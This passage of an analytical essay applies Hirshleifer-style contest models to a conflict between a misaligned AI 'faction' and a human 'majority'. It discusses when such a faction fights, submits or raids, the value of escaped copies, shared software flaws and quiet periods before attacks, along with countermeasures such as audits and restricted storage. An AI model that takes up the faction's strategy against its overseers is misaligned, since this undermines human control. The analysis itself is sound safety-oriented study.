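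Garfinkel and Skaperdas attribute the irrelevance of initial resources to the absence of such complementarity and to risk neutrality. They expect resources to matter again if either assumption is dropped. But in the common-pool model, risk aversion alone doesn't make initial resources matter. The winner gets the whole pool and the loser gets nothing, regardless of who started out richer, so two sides with the same attitude to risk face the same choice and make the same effort. Risk aversion can make their efforts differ only if the loser keeps something and a richer loser keeps more.

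*Achieving Generational Peace in Mali through Intergenerational Mean-Field-Type Game-based Incentives* (2026) models risk-averse sides that each divide their resources between guns and butter. In a war equilibrium, a side's spending on arms rises with its resources, so the poorer side arms less. That contradicts the strong form of the paradox, but it doesn't show that the poorer side commits a smaller fraction of what it has. The faction with 5 units commits all of them and still arms less than the majority, which spends 17.4. In the Mali model, too, a side with few enough resources spends either all of them on arms or none.

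### When each side is a community

In Hirshleifer's model, each side acts as a single decision-maker. The paradox of power can disappear when each side is instead a group whose members also compete with one another.

In *The paradox of power revisited*, Lopez Cruz and Torrens model groups whose members fight each other over resources but cooperate against other groups. In this model, the weak gain their advantage from low productivity rather than from having few resources. Within a group, less productive members do better because they give up less output when they invest in weapons. Between groups, the more productive group does better because it can mobilise resources for the common fight more easily. Lopez Cruz and Torrens use this to explain why unproductive individuals have often lived well, while more developed societies have usually defeated less developed ones.

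Bakshi and Dasgupta reach a similar result with a different model, in which two communities contest a prize of fixed size, such as foreign aid or mineral revenue. Each community has a rich, a middle and a poor member, who also compete for shares of whatever their community wins. Everyone's initial wealth is secure. After the contests, each member spends money on private consumption or on a public good that only their community enjoys, such as a religious institution or a local road.

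Only the rich members pay for the public good, but the others also benefit from it. A poor or middle member who takes money from a rich member therefore also loses some of the public good. This loss matters more to people who are already fairly well off, because they value the public good more relative to further private consumption. As the non-rich members of a community become wealthier, they fight less over the rich members' money and more against the other community.

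Bakshi and Dasgupta illustrate the effect with specific functions, which can be used to calculate how large it can be. Suppose that the poor and middle members have 2 units each in one community and 1 unit each in the other, and that the rich member of each community has 5. If a unit of the public good is worth 0.05, which is within the range their illustration allows, the better-off community wins about 55 per cent of the prize.

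Bakshi and Dasgupta count this as a violation of the paradox, which they take to mean that worse-endowed agents do better at appropriation. But that is a stronger claim than Hirshleifer's. The better-off community in this example has 56 per cent of the wealth (9 of 16 units) and wins slightly less of the prize, 55 per cent. The wealth of the rich members doesn't affect the result in this model, so if both had 20 units instead of 5, the better-off community would still win 55 per cent of the prize but would have only 52 per cent of the wealth. Even a weak form of the paradox would then fail.

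Inside each community, the paradox holds between the poor and middle members, but not between either of them and the rich member. If the poor member has 1 unit and the middle member has 2, the same formulas give the poor member 34 per cent of the community's winnings, the middle member 23 per cent and the rich member 43 per cent.

In the running example, a shared good could give the majority a reason to put more than 17.4 units into fighting. Raising its effort to 45 units would cut the faction's success from 22 to 10 per cent but would also reduce the majority's income by about 15 units. A majority that cared only about income would refuse, but one whose members also shared something the faction might destroy could accept the loss. A shared good could not make the faction fight harder, because the faction already puts everything it has into fighting.

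## What if one side has more at stake or gives up less by fighting?

In the common-pool model, both sides fight over the same output, so winning is worth the same to each. Real rivals often differ in what they stand to gain or lose. They also differ in how much they give up by fighting, since a side with idle resources gives up less than one whose resources are all in use. A fixed-prize contest can represent both differences. The value of the prize doesn't depend on how much effort the sides put into fighting, but it can be higher for one side than for the other.

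The textbook chapter *An Introduction to Contests* writes a side's payoff as its chance of winning times the value it places on the prize, minus the cost of its effort. If side 1 values the prize at V1 and each unit of effort costs it c1, its payoff is

p1 × V1 − c1 × F1

As in the common-pool model, one more unit of effort raises side 1's chance of winning by m × p1 × p2 / F1. Setting the gain from that unit equal to its cost gives side 1's best effort:

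F1 = m × p1 × p2 × V1/c1

Side 2's best effort has the same form, with V2/c2 at the end. Dividing one equation by the other shows that the two efforts are in the ratio V1/c1 to V2/c2. When m is 1, a side's success is therefore its own V/c divided by the sum of V1/c1 and V2/c2.

If each unit of effort uses up one unit of resources, and the faction values the prize at 20 and the majority at 80, the faction wins 20 per cent of the time. It spends 3.2 units and the majority spends 12.8. Net of this spending, the faction's expected gain is 0.8 units and the majority's is 51.2. The sides' total resources don't appear in the formula, so a faction with 50 units would do no better than one with 5.

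A change in one side's valuation also affects the other side's effort. *Rent-Seeking with Asymmetric Valuations* (Nti, 1999) shows that both sides fight harder when the underdog comes to value the prize more, but the underdog cuts its effort when the favourite comes to value it more. If the majority's valuation rose from 80 to 180, the majority would put in 16.2 units of effort and the faction 1.8, and the faction's success would fall to 10 per cent.

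If the faction fights more skilfully, so that each of its units is as effective as four of the majority's, the contest is even. The ratio of their efforts stays at one to four, but both sides commit more, 5 units for the faction and 20 for the majority, because extra effort matters most when the contest is close. Baik, in *Effort levels in contests with two asymmetric players*, finds that effort peaks when the contest is even, and that the less able side can be the likelier winner if it values the prize enough. Greater strength can also make up for weaker motivation, as Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues (2013) note in their review of this literature, *Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking*.

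### What a stake is

A side's stake in these models is the amount of resources it would give up to turn certain defeat into certain victory. Strong feelings alone don't raise the stake, because a faction that cared ten times as much about everything would place ten times the value both on winning (V) and on each unit of resources it spends (c), and so would fight exactly as before.

In *Bridge Burning and Escape Routes*, Pecorino (2018) defines the stake as the gain from winning plus the loss from defeat. A faction that expects to be shut down if it loses therefore has a stake even if victory would bring it little. So does a majority that wants nothing from the faction but has a working economy to protect. The stakes of 20 and 80 could arise if the faction gains 10 by winning and loses 10 in a shutdown, while the majority gains nothing by winning and loses 80 in defeat.

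The faction also gives up less by fighting when losing means shutdown, because anything it has saved would then be worthless to it. *The Power of Money* (Schroyen and Treich, 2016) describes a model by Skaperdas and Gan in which the loser "dies" and the winner keeps only what it hasn't spent. If neither side can capture anything from the other and m is 1, a faction with 5 units puts 2.3 of them (46 per cent) into the fight, and a majority with 95 puts in 12.6 (13 per cent). The faction survives 15 per cent of the time, which is three times its share of all resources but less than its 22 per cent in the common-pool model, where it could also win the majority's output.

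### What a side can afford

When both sides value the prize equally, have the same costs and skill, and m is 1, each spends a quarter of the prize's value, and wealth has no effect. *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power* points out that this result is less surprising than it looks, because the model assumes that skill doesn't depend on wealth.

A side whose resources are worth less than a quarter of the prize puts them all into the fight and falls behind. The table shows what happens to a faction with 5 units and a majority with 95 as the prize becomes more valuable to both.

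| Value of the prize to each side | Faction's effort | Majority's effort | Faction's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 3 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 5 | 5 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 5 | 17.4 | 0.22 |
| 500 | 5 | 45 | 0.10 |
| 2,000 | 5 | 95 | 0.05 |

A prize can be worth more than everything a side now owns, because it may include many years of future output. But effort must come from present resources, unless a side can borrow or steal more. Once the prize is worth more than 20, only the majority can respond by fighting harder. At 2,000, both sides commit all their resources, and the faction's success equals its share of resources. The paradox of power is strongest in small disputes and disappears when the stakes are high enough that both sides commit everything.

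The same limit reduces the advantage a faction gets from having more at stake. If the faction's stake were 80 and the majority's only 20, the faction would win 80 per cent of the time if it could spend 12.8 units. It has only 5, which the majority matches, so each side wins half the time. Raising the faction's stake to 800 would change nothing. A majority that underestimates its own stake is a greater danger here than a faction with nothing to lose, because the majority would spend less, while the faction is already spending all it has.

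### What fighting costs in lost production

When two sides fight over their combined output, the less productive side gives up less by fighting. Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that this side then puts more into fighting and wins more often. When m is 1, the ratio of the two sides' efforts is the inverse square root of the ratio of their productivities.

When they were equally productive, the sides with 40 and 60 units of resources each spent 25 on fighting. If the richer side produces 2.25 units of output for every unit of resources, while the poorer side still produces one, the richer side spends only 23.3 on fighting and the poorer side spends 35. The poorer side then takes 60 per cent of the output and ends with 52.5 units, while the richer side gets 35. In peace, the poorer side would have earned 40 and the richer side 135. Garfinkel and Skaperdas see the same pattern in much of human history,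 when kings, lords and knights owed their standard of living to their power to coerce rather than to what they produced.

Making the majority more productive doesn't help a faction with 5 units in this way, since the faction already spends everything on fighting. The majority's own effort also stays at 17.4, because higher productivity raises its gain from fighting and the output it gives up by the same proportion. Low productivity matters more for a larger faction that has to choose between fighting and producing. Even then, the choice depends on how good the faction is at fighting compared with producing. Software that is good at breaking into computer systems may also be good at legitimate programming, in which case it would give up a lot of output by fighting.

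The majority can also reduce the prize being fought over. If both sides value the prize at 100, the majority spends 17.4 units and loses another 22.4 on average through defeat, for a total loss of 39.7 (figures are rounded). If security measures put four fifths of the prize beyond the faction's reach, each side spends 5 on the remaining 20. The majority's total loss then falls to 15, even though the faction's chance of winning rises from 22 to 50 per cent. The security measures would therefore be worth up to 24.7 units to the majority.

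Garfinkel and Skaperdas cite a 1995 model by Grossman and Kim that distinguishes attack from defence. In the basic models, the same fighting effort is used for both, but spending on locks, backups or isolated networks protects output without threatening anyone.

### When each side needs the other's output

So far, the two sides' outputs have simply added up, which is the case where Hirshleifer's index of complementarity, s, is 1. If E1 and E2 are the resources that the sides put into production, his general formula for total output is

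(E1^(1/s) + E2^(1/s))^s

If s is 2 and neither side fights, the faction's resources of 5 and the majority's 95 produce 143.6 in total instead of 100, because each side's work makes the other's more valuable. If each side received its marginal product for every unit it contributed, the faction would get 26.8 and the majority 116.8.

In the common-pool contest with m at 1, the faction still puts 4.6 of its 5 units into fighting and the majority still puts in 17.4. Output falls to 88.9, of which the faction gets 18.6 on average and the majority 70.3. Unlike when s was 1, the faction would be better off with peace, but complementarity hardly changes how much it fights, because without an enforceable agreement it can still take the majority's output.

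This gives both sides a reason to look for such an agreement. Garfinkel and Skaperdas give the example of a country that conquers territory after its inhabitants have fled and ends up with too much land for its workers. A faction that seized data centres but not the people who maintain them would have a similar problem. But a value of 2 for s is a favourable assumption for the faction. If the faction uses the same kind of hardware and does the same kind of work as the majority, the majority can easily replace its contribution, and s will be close to 1.

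### How wealth changes the motive

The models so far assume that a unit of resources is worth as much to a rich side as to a poor one. Schroyen and Treich drop this assumption and find that wealth has two opposing effects. A richer side gives up less by spending a unit on the fight, because each unit is worth less to it, but for the same reason it gains less from winning additional resources.

Which effect matters depends on the kind of contest. In a war fought purely over ideology, effort uses up resources but the prize isn't a resource, so the richer side fights harder. In a sports competition for money, the prize is a resource but the training effort isn't, so the poorer side tries harder. When both prize and effort are resources, as in lobbying for a subsidy, the two effects cancel out exactly if a side's attitude to a gamble of a given size doesn't depend on how rich it is. If risk aversion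 falls with wealth in a particular way, the richer side spends more, because spending on a contest is a gamble.

A misaligned faction might want control over some outcome more than it wants resources, and its conflict with the majority would then resemble an ideological war. Suppose that every doubling of a side's remaining resources adds the same amount to its satisfaction, that victory adds equally to both sides' satisfaction, and that m is 1. Both sides then commit the same fraction of their resources, so the poorer side no longer has any advantage and the faction's success is 5 per cent. If satisfaction instead grows with the square root of remaining resources, and the prize is small enough that both sides spend only a little, the faction's success is about 19 per cent.

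Some experimental evidence suggests that both effects exist. In *The effects of conflict budget on the intensity of conflict*, Baik, Chowdhury and Ramalingam (2020) varied how much players could spend while keeping the predicted bid for risk-neutral players the same. Bids rose between the low and medium budgets but fell between the medium and high ones, perhaps because players with more money cared less about winning.

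### Leaving the loser a way out

The faction's stake includes what it would lose in defeat, so the majority can lower that stake by making defeat less harmful to the faction. Pecorino traces this idea to Sun Tzu's advice to leave an enemy a path of retreat, and gives the modern example of offering asylum to dictators, who may try to stay in power if the alternative is prison.

In the earlier example, the faction had a stake of 20, half of which was its loss from a shutdown. If the majority could credibly promise to store defeated systems and run them again later under restrictions, and this removed the loss, the faction's stake would fall to 10. Its effort would drop from 3.2 units to 1.0 and the majority's from 12.8 to 7.9. The faction's chance of winning would fall from 20 to 11 per cent, but its expected payoff would rise by 9.3 units because defeat would no longer bring that loss. The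 majority's expected payoff would rise by 12. Pecorino proves that both sides gain in every equilibrium of his model in which both fight. Proposals to give AI systems legal standing or a share of output would work partly by reducing the stake in the same way.

An exit can even end the contest when fighting is slightly more decisive. At m = 1.15, the faction would fight if it expected a shutdown but concede if it had an exit.

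The opposite tactic is to burn one's own bridges, as an army does when it destroys its only route of retreat so that it has to fight. If the faction raised its loss from defeat from 10 to 15, its chance of winning would rise from 20 to 24 per cent, but its expected payoff would fall by 4.4 units. Pecorino finds that burning bridges can benefit a side only if it makes the rival concede, which requires m to be above 1. The faction would also need a larger stake than the majority and enough resources to make the threat credible.

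Pecorino's model covers only one battle, and he warns that an opponent who escapes may return to fight again. So the majority's promise would be much safer if stored systems couldn't copy themselves or regain control of computing power. The faction also has to believe the promise. Pecorino mentions a reading of Sun Tzu in which the path of retreat leads into an ambush, and a faction that suspected a similar trap would fight as hard as if it had no exit.

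## How decisive must fighting be before the richer side gains?

Most of the results so far are for m at or close to 1. When m is higher, a lead in effort counts for more. In the common-pool contest, only the majority can extend its lead, because the faction has already committed all 5 of its units. Hirshleifer found that the richer side eventually gains as m rises, but how high m must be depends heavily on the model.

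### Where the faction breaks even

When the faction puts everything into fighting, the pool consists of whatever the majority produces, and the majority's best effort is still F2 = m × p1 × I. Writing out p1 and I gives

F2 × (5^m + F2^m) = m × 5^m × (95 − F2)

If m is 2, this becomes F2³ + 75 × F2 = 4,750, and the majority spends about 15.3 units. The table gives the solutions for several values of m.

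| m | Majority's effort | Total output | Faction's success | Faction's income | Majority's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14.8 | 80.2 | 36.8% | 29.5 | 50.7 |
| 1 | 17.4 | 77.6 | 22.4% | 17.4 | 60.3 |
| 2 | 15.3 | 79.7 | 9.6% | 7.7 | 72.0 |
| 3 | 13.1 | 81.9 | 5.3% | 4.4 | 77.6 |
| 4 | 11.5 | 83.5 | 3.4% | 2.9 | 80.6 |

When m is about 3.1, the faction's success falls to 5 per cent, which equals its starting share of resources. Above that value, the majority ends with a larger share than it started with, so even the weak form of the paradox fails.

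The faction's income matches its peacetime level at a lower m, about 2.7. Between 2.7 and 3.1, the faction is poorer than it would have been in peace, but its share of total income is still larger because the majority has lost a larger fraction of its income. However decisive fighting is, the majority has to spend more than 5 units to stay ahead of the faction, so its income stays below 90, compared with the 95 it would have earned in peace.

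As m rises from 1 to 4, the majority spends less and wins more, because a smaller lead in spending is enough. At m = 1, it spends 3.5 times as much as the faction, and its success is 78 per cent. At m = 4, it spends 2.3 times as much, and its success is 97 per cent.

### Why the break-even point depends on the faction's size

The same equation gives the break-even value of m for factions of other sizes.

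| Faction's share of all resources | Break-even m |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.6 |
| 1% | 3.7 |
| 5% | 3.1 |
| 11.1% | 3.0 |
| 20% | 3.2 |
| 30% | 3.8 |
| 40% | 6.2 |

The lowest break-even value of m is exactly 3, for a faction with one ninth of all resources. If m is below 3, the richer side loses ground in this model whatever the two sides' sizes.

Very small factions are hard to push back because the majority has little to recover from them. To hold a faction with 1 unit to its starting share, the majority needs odds of 99 to 1. At m = 3, that takes 4.6 units of effort, but the majority does best to spend only 4.1, which leaves the faction with 1.4 per cent of the pool. Winning back the other 0.4 per cent would use more resources than it would recover.

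Large factions are hard to push back for a different reason. A majority with 60 units can outspend a faction with 40 only by giving up most of its own production. When the decisiveness parameter m is 4 or less, the two sides spend the same amount and split the pool equally. It must be much higher than 4 before a modest lead in effort gives the majority more than its original 60 per cent.

### Why the faction never gives up in this model

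Even at m = 10, where its success is only 0.9 per cent, the faction puts all 5 units into fighting. Anything it produced would go into the common pool, and it would have no chance of winning the pool without fighting.

Each side also always has a single best level of effort, which never jumps to zero. A side's income is its success multiplied by the pool, so its best effort depends on the percentage by which an extra unit of effort raises its success. In the ratio form, that percentage falls with each extra unit, at any m. Garfinkel and Skaperdas state this falling percentage as the condition for an equilibrium to exist in the common-pool model.

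### When the faction could keep what it doesn't spend

In the fixed-prize contest, a side that stays out keeps its resources, so fighting is worthwhile only if the side expects to win back at least what it spends. Suppose the faction values the prize at 5 and the majority values it at 20. The ratio is still one quarter, as in the earlier example with values of 20 and 80, but now the faction has enough resources to spend as much as the prize is worth to it.

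The faction's expected gain is p1 × V1 − F1, and its best effort is m × p1 × p2 × V1. Substituting the second into the first gives an expected gain of

p1 × V1 × (1 − m × p2)

This is negative if m × p2 is above 1, in which case the faction would rather stay out. In the ratio form, p2 is 1/(1 + (V1/V2)^m) when both sides choose their best efforts. The faction therefore fights for certain only if

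m ≤ 1 + (V1/V2)^m

where V1 is the lower of the two values. Nti proved that this condition is necessary and sufficient for a unique pure equilibrium, meaning one in which each side chooses a single effort for certain. If both sides value the prize equally, m can be as high as 2. The limit falls to 1.38 if one side values the prize half as much as the other, and to 1.19 if it values it a quarter as much.

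The faction stops gaining at m = 1.19 in this model, compared with about 3 in the common-pool model, because a faction whose own resources are safe is much easier to discourage than one that would lose everything anyway.

The condition always holds when m is 1 or less, and Garfinkel and Skaperdas note that models often keep m in that range for technical reasons. Corchón credits Pérez-Castrillo and Verdier (1992) with an early study of higher values. Restricting m simplifies the mathematics, but it also limits the models to conflicts in which the poorer side does comparatively well. The common use of this restriction should not count as evidence that real conflicts are like that.

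### Staying out part of the time

Above the limit, the faction can't always stay out of the fight. If the majority knew the faction would never fight, it would cut its effort to almost nothing, and the faction could then win with little effort. The only equilibrium is mixed, meaning at least one side chooses at random among several levels of effort.

Wang (2010), in *The Optimal Accuracy Level in Asymmetric Contests*, constructed equilibria for all positive values of m when the two sides differ in ability. Ewerhart (2021), in *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest*, credits his own earlier work and that of Feng and Lu, both from 2017, with characterising the equilibrium just above the limit. The stronger side chooses one effort for certain, while the weaker side sometimes spends nothing and sometimes spends a fixed positive amount. (A similar pattern occurs under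 the difference form.)

The faction will randomise only if fighting and staying out are equally good, so its expected gain from fighting must be zero. This requires m × p2 to equal 1, so if m is 1.5, the majority must win two thirds of the fights that take place. The faction then puts in effort equal to a third of the prize's value to it, or 1.67 units, and the majority must put in 2.65 to win two thirds of the time. That is the majority's best effort only if the faction fights 40 per cent of the time. Since the faction wins a third of those fights, it wins about 13 per cent of the time overall.

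| m | How often the faction fights | Faction's effort when it fights | Majority's effort | Faction's overall chance of winning | Faction's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | always | 0.56 | 2.22 | 33% | 1.11 |
| 1 | always | 0.80 | 3.20 | 20% | 0.20 |
| 1.19 | always | 0.80 | 3.22 | 16% | 0 |
| 1.5 | 40% | 1.67 | 2.65 | 13% | 0 |
| 2 | 25% | 2.50 | 2.50 | 12.5% | 0 |

As m rises above 1.19, the faction fights less often but harder. At m = 2, it matches the majority's effort whenever it fights. Long quiet periods are part of the equilibrium, so a majority that saw no attacks for a while could be wrong to conclude that the faction had become harmless.

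### When the larger effort always wins

As m grows without limit, the contest becomes an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays its bid and the highest bid wins. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries analysed such auctions in 1996.

Suppose the prize is worth 5 to the faction and 20 to the majority. The majority chooses an effort at random between 0 and 5, with every amount equally likely. The faction stays out three times in four and otherwise chooses in the same way. If the faction spends 2, it wins with probability 2/5, which is worth 2 units to it, so it breaks even, as it would with any other amount up to 5. The majority expects a gain of 15 whatever it spends in that range, because each extra unit of effort raises its chance of winning by one twentieth, which is worth exactly one unit when the prize is worth 20. When the faction enters, the sides are evenly matched, so it wins one time in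 eight overall.

Alcalde and Dahm showed in 2010 that any contest in ratio form with m above 2 has the same average efforts and chances of winning as the all-pay auction. Raising m from 2 to 20 in this example would not reduce the faction's chance below one in eight. In the common-pool model, that chance keeps falling towards zero because the majority knows the faction will spend exactly 5 and can spend slightly more. In this example, the majority would have to spend 5 every time to be safe, which isn't worthwhile against a faction that usually stays out.

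The one-in-eight chance also depends on the faction's budget. If the prize were worth 20 to the faction and 80 to the majority, and the faction still had only 5 units, it could bid at most a quarter of what the prize was worth to it. In the all-pay auction, the majority would then bid 5 units three quarters of the time (assuming that it wins ties). The faction would stay out 15 times in 16 and win less than 1 per cent of the time.

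### Losing ground, staying out and being destroyed

Neither model shows that the weaker side disappears when fighting is decisive. In the common-pool model with m at 4, the faction loses ground, but if success means a share of the pool, it still has an income of 2.9 units, which may be enough for it to survive. If success means a probability of winning, the majority gains ground on average but still has about one chance in 29 of losing everything.

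A faction that stays out of a fixed-prize contest gives up the prize and keeps its resources. If the prize is a contract or a new data centre, the faction can carry on as before. If the faction also stands to be shut down, staying out means accepting the shutdown. But this assumes that the majority shuts down a defeated opponent, and under that assumption losing at m = 1 would be just as fatal. The majority must also be able to find all of the faction to destroy it.

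*Anarchy and Its Breakdown* comes closer to linking decisiveness with survival. Hirshleifer argues that a balance between armed rivals lasts only if decisiveness is low and incomes stay above the viability minimum. Otherwise the balance gives way either to a shapeless disorder he calls "amorphy" or to a more organised system, such as a hierarchy. A faction at the bottom of a hierarchy has lost its independence, but whoever is at the top may still have reasons to keep that faction running.

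### What makes a conflict more or less decisive

Jia and Skaperdas (2011), in *Technologies of Conflict*, interpret m as a measure of noise, with a higher m meaning less noise, so anything that makes luck cancel out should raise m.

Splitting one large battle into many independent ones makes the conflict more decisive if the side that wins most of them takes the prize. Suppose the faction puts in a quarter of the majority's effort and m is 1 in each battle, so the faction has a 20 per cent chance of winning each one. With three battles, its chance of taking the prize falls to 10 per cent, the same as in a single battle with m at about 1.6. With nine battles, its chance is 2 per cent, the same as in a single battle with m at about 2.8.

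*Generalized Multidimensional Contests* (2026) analyses two unequal contestants who fight several battles at once, with m at most 1 in each. When the prize goes to the winner of most of n battles, a very weak side's chance grows with its effort raised to the power m × (n + 1)/2. A pure equilibrium then exists for every degree of inequality only if m in each battle is at most 2/(n + 1), which is one half for three battles. Several noisy battles together can therefore drive the weaker side out even though no single battle would.

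Shared weaknesses undo this effect. If the majority runs the same flawed software everywhere, all nine battles may depend on whether the faction finds that one flaw, and its chance of winning rises back to 20 per cent. The effect also depends on the rule for victory. If the faction needed to win only one of nine independent battles, perhaps because a single escaped copy would be enough, it would succeed 87 per cent of the time, and adding battles would raise its chance further.

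The decisiveness parameter, m, also depends on whether effort has increasing returns. In a race for a breakthrough, where the side with the best idea wins, m is above 1 if doubling a side's computing power more than doubles the number of independent ideas it can try, and below 1 if the extra computing power mostly produces variations on the same idea.

In some contests, a designer can choose m. Wang treats m as the accuracy with which the designer, such as a court or an examiner, identifies the better performer. Sahm (2022), in *Optimal Accuracy of Unbiased Tullock Contests with Two Heterogeneous Players*, finds that a designer should set m at 2 or more to make the stronger side win as often as possible. A designer who wants the most total effort should choose a lower m, at which both sides are certain to fight. If the two sides value the prize at 5 and 20, total effort peaks at about 4.0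 units when m is near 1.1 and falls to 3.1 when m is 2 or more.

The majority would therefore usually prefer a more accurate contest, with thorough audits and many independent checks instead of a single test that luck could decide. In both models, its expected gain rises with m. But accuracy favours the side that is actually stronger, which may not be the side with more resources. If each of the faction's units were as effective as 19 of the majority's, the faction's success in the common-pool contest would be 71 per cent at m = 1 and 75 per cent at m = 3.

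## When does the weaker side submit, and when does it strike now and then?

Under the ratio form, a side that spends nothing on fighting gets nothing, so the weaker side never gives up permanently. Under the difference form, the weaker side has some chance of success even if it doesn't fight, so giving up can be its best choice.

### Keeping a fixed lead

Suppose again that two sides fight over a fixed prize and that each unit of effort costs one unit of resources. Under the difference form, one more unit of effort raises side 1's chance of winning by k × p1 × p2. If side 1 fights at all, its best effort is where the gain from the last unit equals its cost:

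k × p1 × p2 × V1 = 1

This condition fixes side 1's chance of winning. Since that chance depends only on the gap between the two sides' efforts, the condition also fixes the gap. If the rival adds 10 units, side 1 does best to add 10 as well.

The product p1 × p2 is at most one quarter, reached when the efforts are equal. A side that values the prize at 4/k or less therefore never gains from fighting, whatever its rival does. For a side that values it more, two chances of winning satisfy the equation, one below a half and one above. The lower one is a local minimum of the side's payoff, because each unit of effort is worth more than the last until the efforts are equal. A side that stops before that point misses the most useful units, so if it gains from making any effort, its best choice is to make more than its rival.

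But a side has to spend more to keep its lead as its rival spends more. If k is 0.04 and a side values the prize at 150, it wants a lead of 32.9 units, which gives it a 79 per cent chance of winning.

| Rival's effort | Effort needed to keep the lead | Payoff from keeping the lead | Payoff from spending nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.9 | 85.4 | 75.0 |
| 40 | 72.9 | 45.4 | 25.2 |
| 79.4 | 112.3 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
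| 100 | 132.9 | −14.6 | 2.7 |

Once the rival spends more than 79.4, the side's best response drops from 112.3 straight to zero.

Two sides can't both be ahead, so they can't both settle on a fixed positive effort. Hirshleifer points out that this result depends on every unit of effort requiring the same sacrifice. If each further unit requires a larger sacrifice, both sides may fight at steady levels.

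### Hirshleifer's example of submission

In an example from his 1989 article, the stronger side values the prize at 400, the weaker side values it at 100, and k is 0.04. The stronger side spends 65.8 units and wins 93.3 per cent of the prize. The weaker side spends nothing and keeps 6.7 per cent. In the ratio form with m at 1, the weaker side would spend 16 units and win 20 per cent, for a net gain of 4 units instead of 6.7.

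The weaker side's value of 100 is exactly 4/k, so it wouldn't fight even if the stronger side spent nothing. Deterrence plays a part only at higher values. A side that valued the prize at 120 would fight an opponent who spent nothing, but it would submit to one who spent 65.8. Submission remains the equilibrium until the weaker side's value reaches about 137. (This limit and the other figures below for k = 0.04 follow from the formulas, and neither Hirshleifer nor Ewerhart reports them.)

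If k is 0.2, the earlier contest between a faction with a stake of 20 and a majority with a stake of 80 is the same as Hirshleifer's, with every quantity divided by five. The majority spends 13.2 units, while the faction spends nothing and keeps 6.7 per cent.

### Peace, submission, insurgency and war

Hirshleifer knew that some of these contests have no equilibrium in fixed efforts, but he left the mixed equilibria for later work. Ewerhart worked them out in 2021 and proved that each contest has exactly one equilibrium if luck follows a logistic or normal distribution.

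As a step in his proof, Ewerhart shows that the contest is equivalent to a zero-sum game. Dividing each side's payoff by its value for the prize gives its chance of winning minus its scaled spending. Adding the rival's scaled spending to a side's payoff doesn't change that side's choices, because it can't control what the rival spends. After this change, whatever one side gains the other loses. Ewerhart also shows that each side chooses among a finite number of spending levels, and that the weaker side spends nothing at least some of the time.

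He uses "the weaker side" to mean the side that values the prize less, if costs and fighting ability are equal. The equilibrium takes one of four forms.

| Kind | Stronger side's effort | Weaker side's effort | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peace | None | None | Both values are at most 4/k |
| Submission | Fixed | None | Only the stronger side's value is above 4/k, or the weaker side's is above it but still too low |
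| Insurgency | Fixed | Usually none, sometimes a large attack | The weaker side's value is too high for submission, but the stronger side's is still much higher |
| War | Random | Random | Both values are above 4/k, and neither is high enough for the other kinds |

If k is 0.04 and the stronger side values the prize at 400, the weaker side submits when it values the prize at 137 or less. Insurgency occurs when its value is between 137 and about 153, and war occurs from there up to 400. The range for insurgency is therefore narrow in this example. Ewerhart also calls war "mutual raids", which is a better description because the two sides don't necessarily fight all the time.

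The two sides can approach the equilibrium without calculating it. Ewerhart considers a simple learning process in which each side picks the best response to how often its rival has chosen each level of effort in the past. He proves that the frequencies of their choices approach the equilibrium.

### A steady force and occasional attacks

Suppose the values are 400 and 150, which leads to insurgency. The stronger side keeps a steady force of 79.4 units, the level in the first table at which the weaker side is indifferent between attacking and doing nothing. The weaker side does nothing 81 per cent of the time. In the other 19 per cent, it attacks with 112.3 units and usually wins.

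If the weaker side never attacked, the stronger side could save resources by reducing its force. If attacks were very common, the stronger side would gain from a larger force, because extra units matter most when the contest is close. A force of 79.4 is best only at one attack frequency between these extremes. The next table shows what happens when either side's value changes.

| Stronger side's value | Weaker side's value | Steady force | How often the weaker side attacks | Size of attack | Weaker side's overall chance of winning |
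|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 140 | 69.4 | 6% | 99.2 | 10% |
| 400 | 150 | 79.4 | 19% | 112.3 | 18% |
| 500 | 150 | 79.4 | 9% | 112.3 | 11% |

The weaker side attacks more often and with more force when it values the prize more, and less often but with the same force when the stronger side values the prize more. Ewerhart proves both results in general. The stronger side's force depends only on the weaker side's value, because it is the force that makes the weaker side indifferent between attacking and submitting. The attacks stop when the stronger side's value reaches about 649.

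A greater stake can also leave the weaker side worse off. When the stake is worth 137, the weaker side submits to a force of 65.8 and keeps a share worth 9.2 units without spending anything. At 150, it faces a larger force and its expected payoff falls to 6.0.

In the ratio form, the weaker side also withdraws at random when m is high enough, but for m up to 2 its occasional attacks never exceed the stronger side's effort. Under the difference form its attacks always exceed that effort, and a faction with few resources may be unable to mount them. With k at 0.2 and stakes of 80 and 30, an attack would take 22.5 units. A faction with 5 units can't exceed the majority's effort, so it submits even though its stake is high enough for insurgency.

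Such a faction could still raid small targets. If the target is worth 16 to the majority and 6 to the faction, and k is 1, the majority guards it with 3.2 units. The faction again attacks 19 per cent of the time, using 4.5 units. The majority has ample resources for a larger guard, but the target isn't valuable enough to justify one.

### When weapons become cheaper

Halving a side's cost of effort, doubling the value it places on the prize and doubling its fighting ability all have the same effect on the kind of equilibrium. In Hirshleifer's example of submission, a 27 per cent fall in the weaker side's costs is enough to start an insurgency, and a fall of about 35 per cent leads to war. Ewerhart suggests the North American fur trade as a possible historical case, because it made firearms affordable for Native Americans in the seventeenth century.

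At the point where insurgency turns into war in this example, the stronger side does equally well with its steady force of about 82 units or a larger one of about 112. Beyond that point, it varies its effort too. In other cases, the stronger side begins to withdraw from time to time, like a police force that can't control some rural areas at all hours.

War can also result if weapons become cheaper for both sides. Two sides that each value the prize at 100 are at peace when k is 0.04, but any equal fall in their costs ends the peace. Halving both sides' costs turns Hirshleifer's example of submission into war.

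An improvement that only one side can use may instead end the fighting. Ewerhart's example is the atomic bomb, which turned war into submission in the Second World War. He found it much harder to think of conflicts that ended peacefully because of better weapons. His examples illustrate the model but don't test it, since nobody measured the sides' values or k in these conflicts.

Only the product of k and each side's value matters, so more luck (a lower k) has the opposite effect to making weapons cheaper for both sides. A large enough fall in k turns war into peace. As k grows without limit, the sides' expected payoffs approach those of the all-pay auction.

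### When luck has a limit

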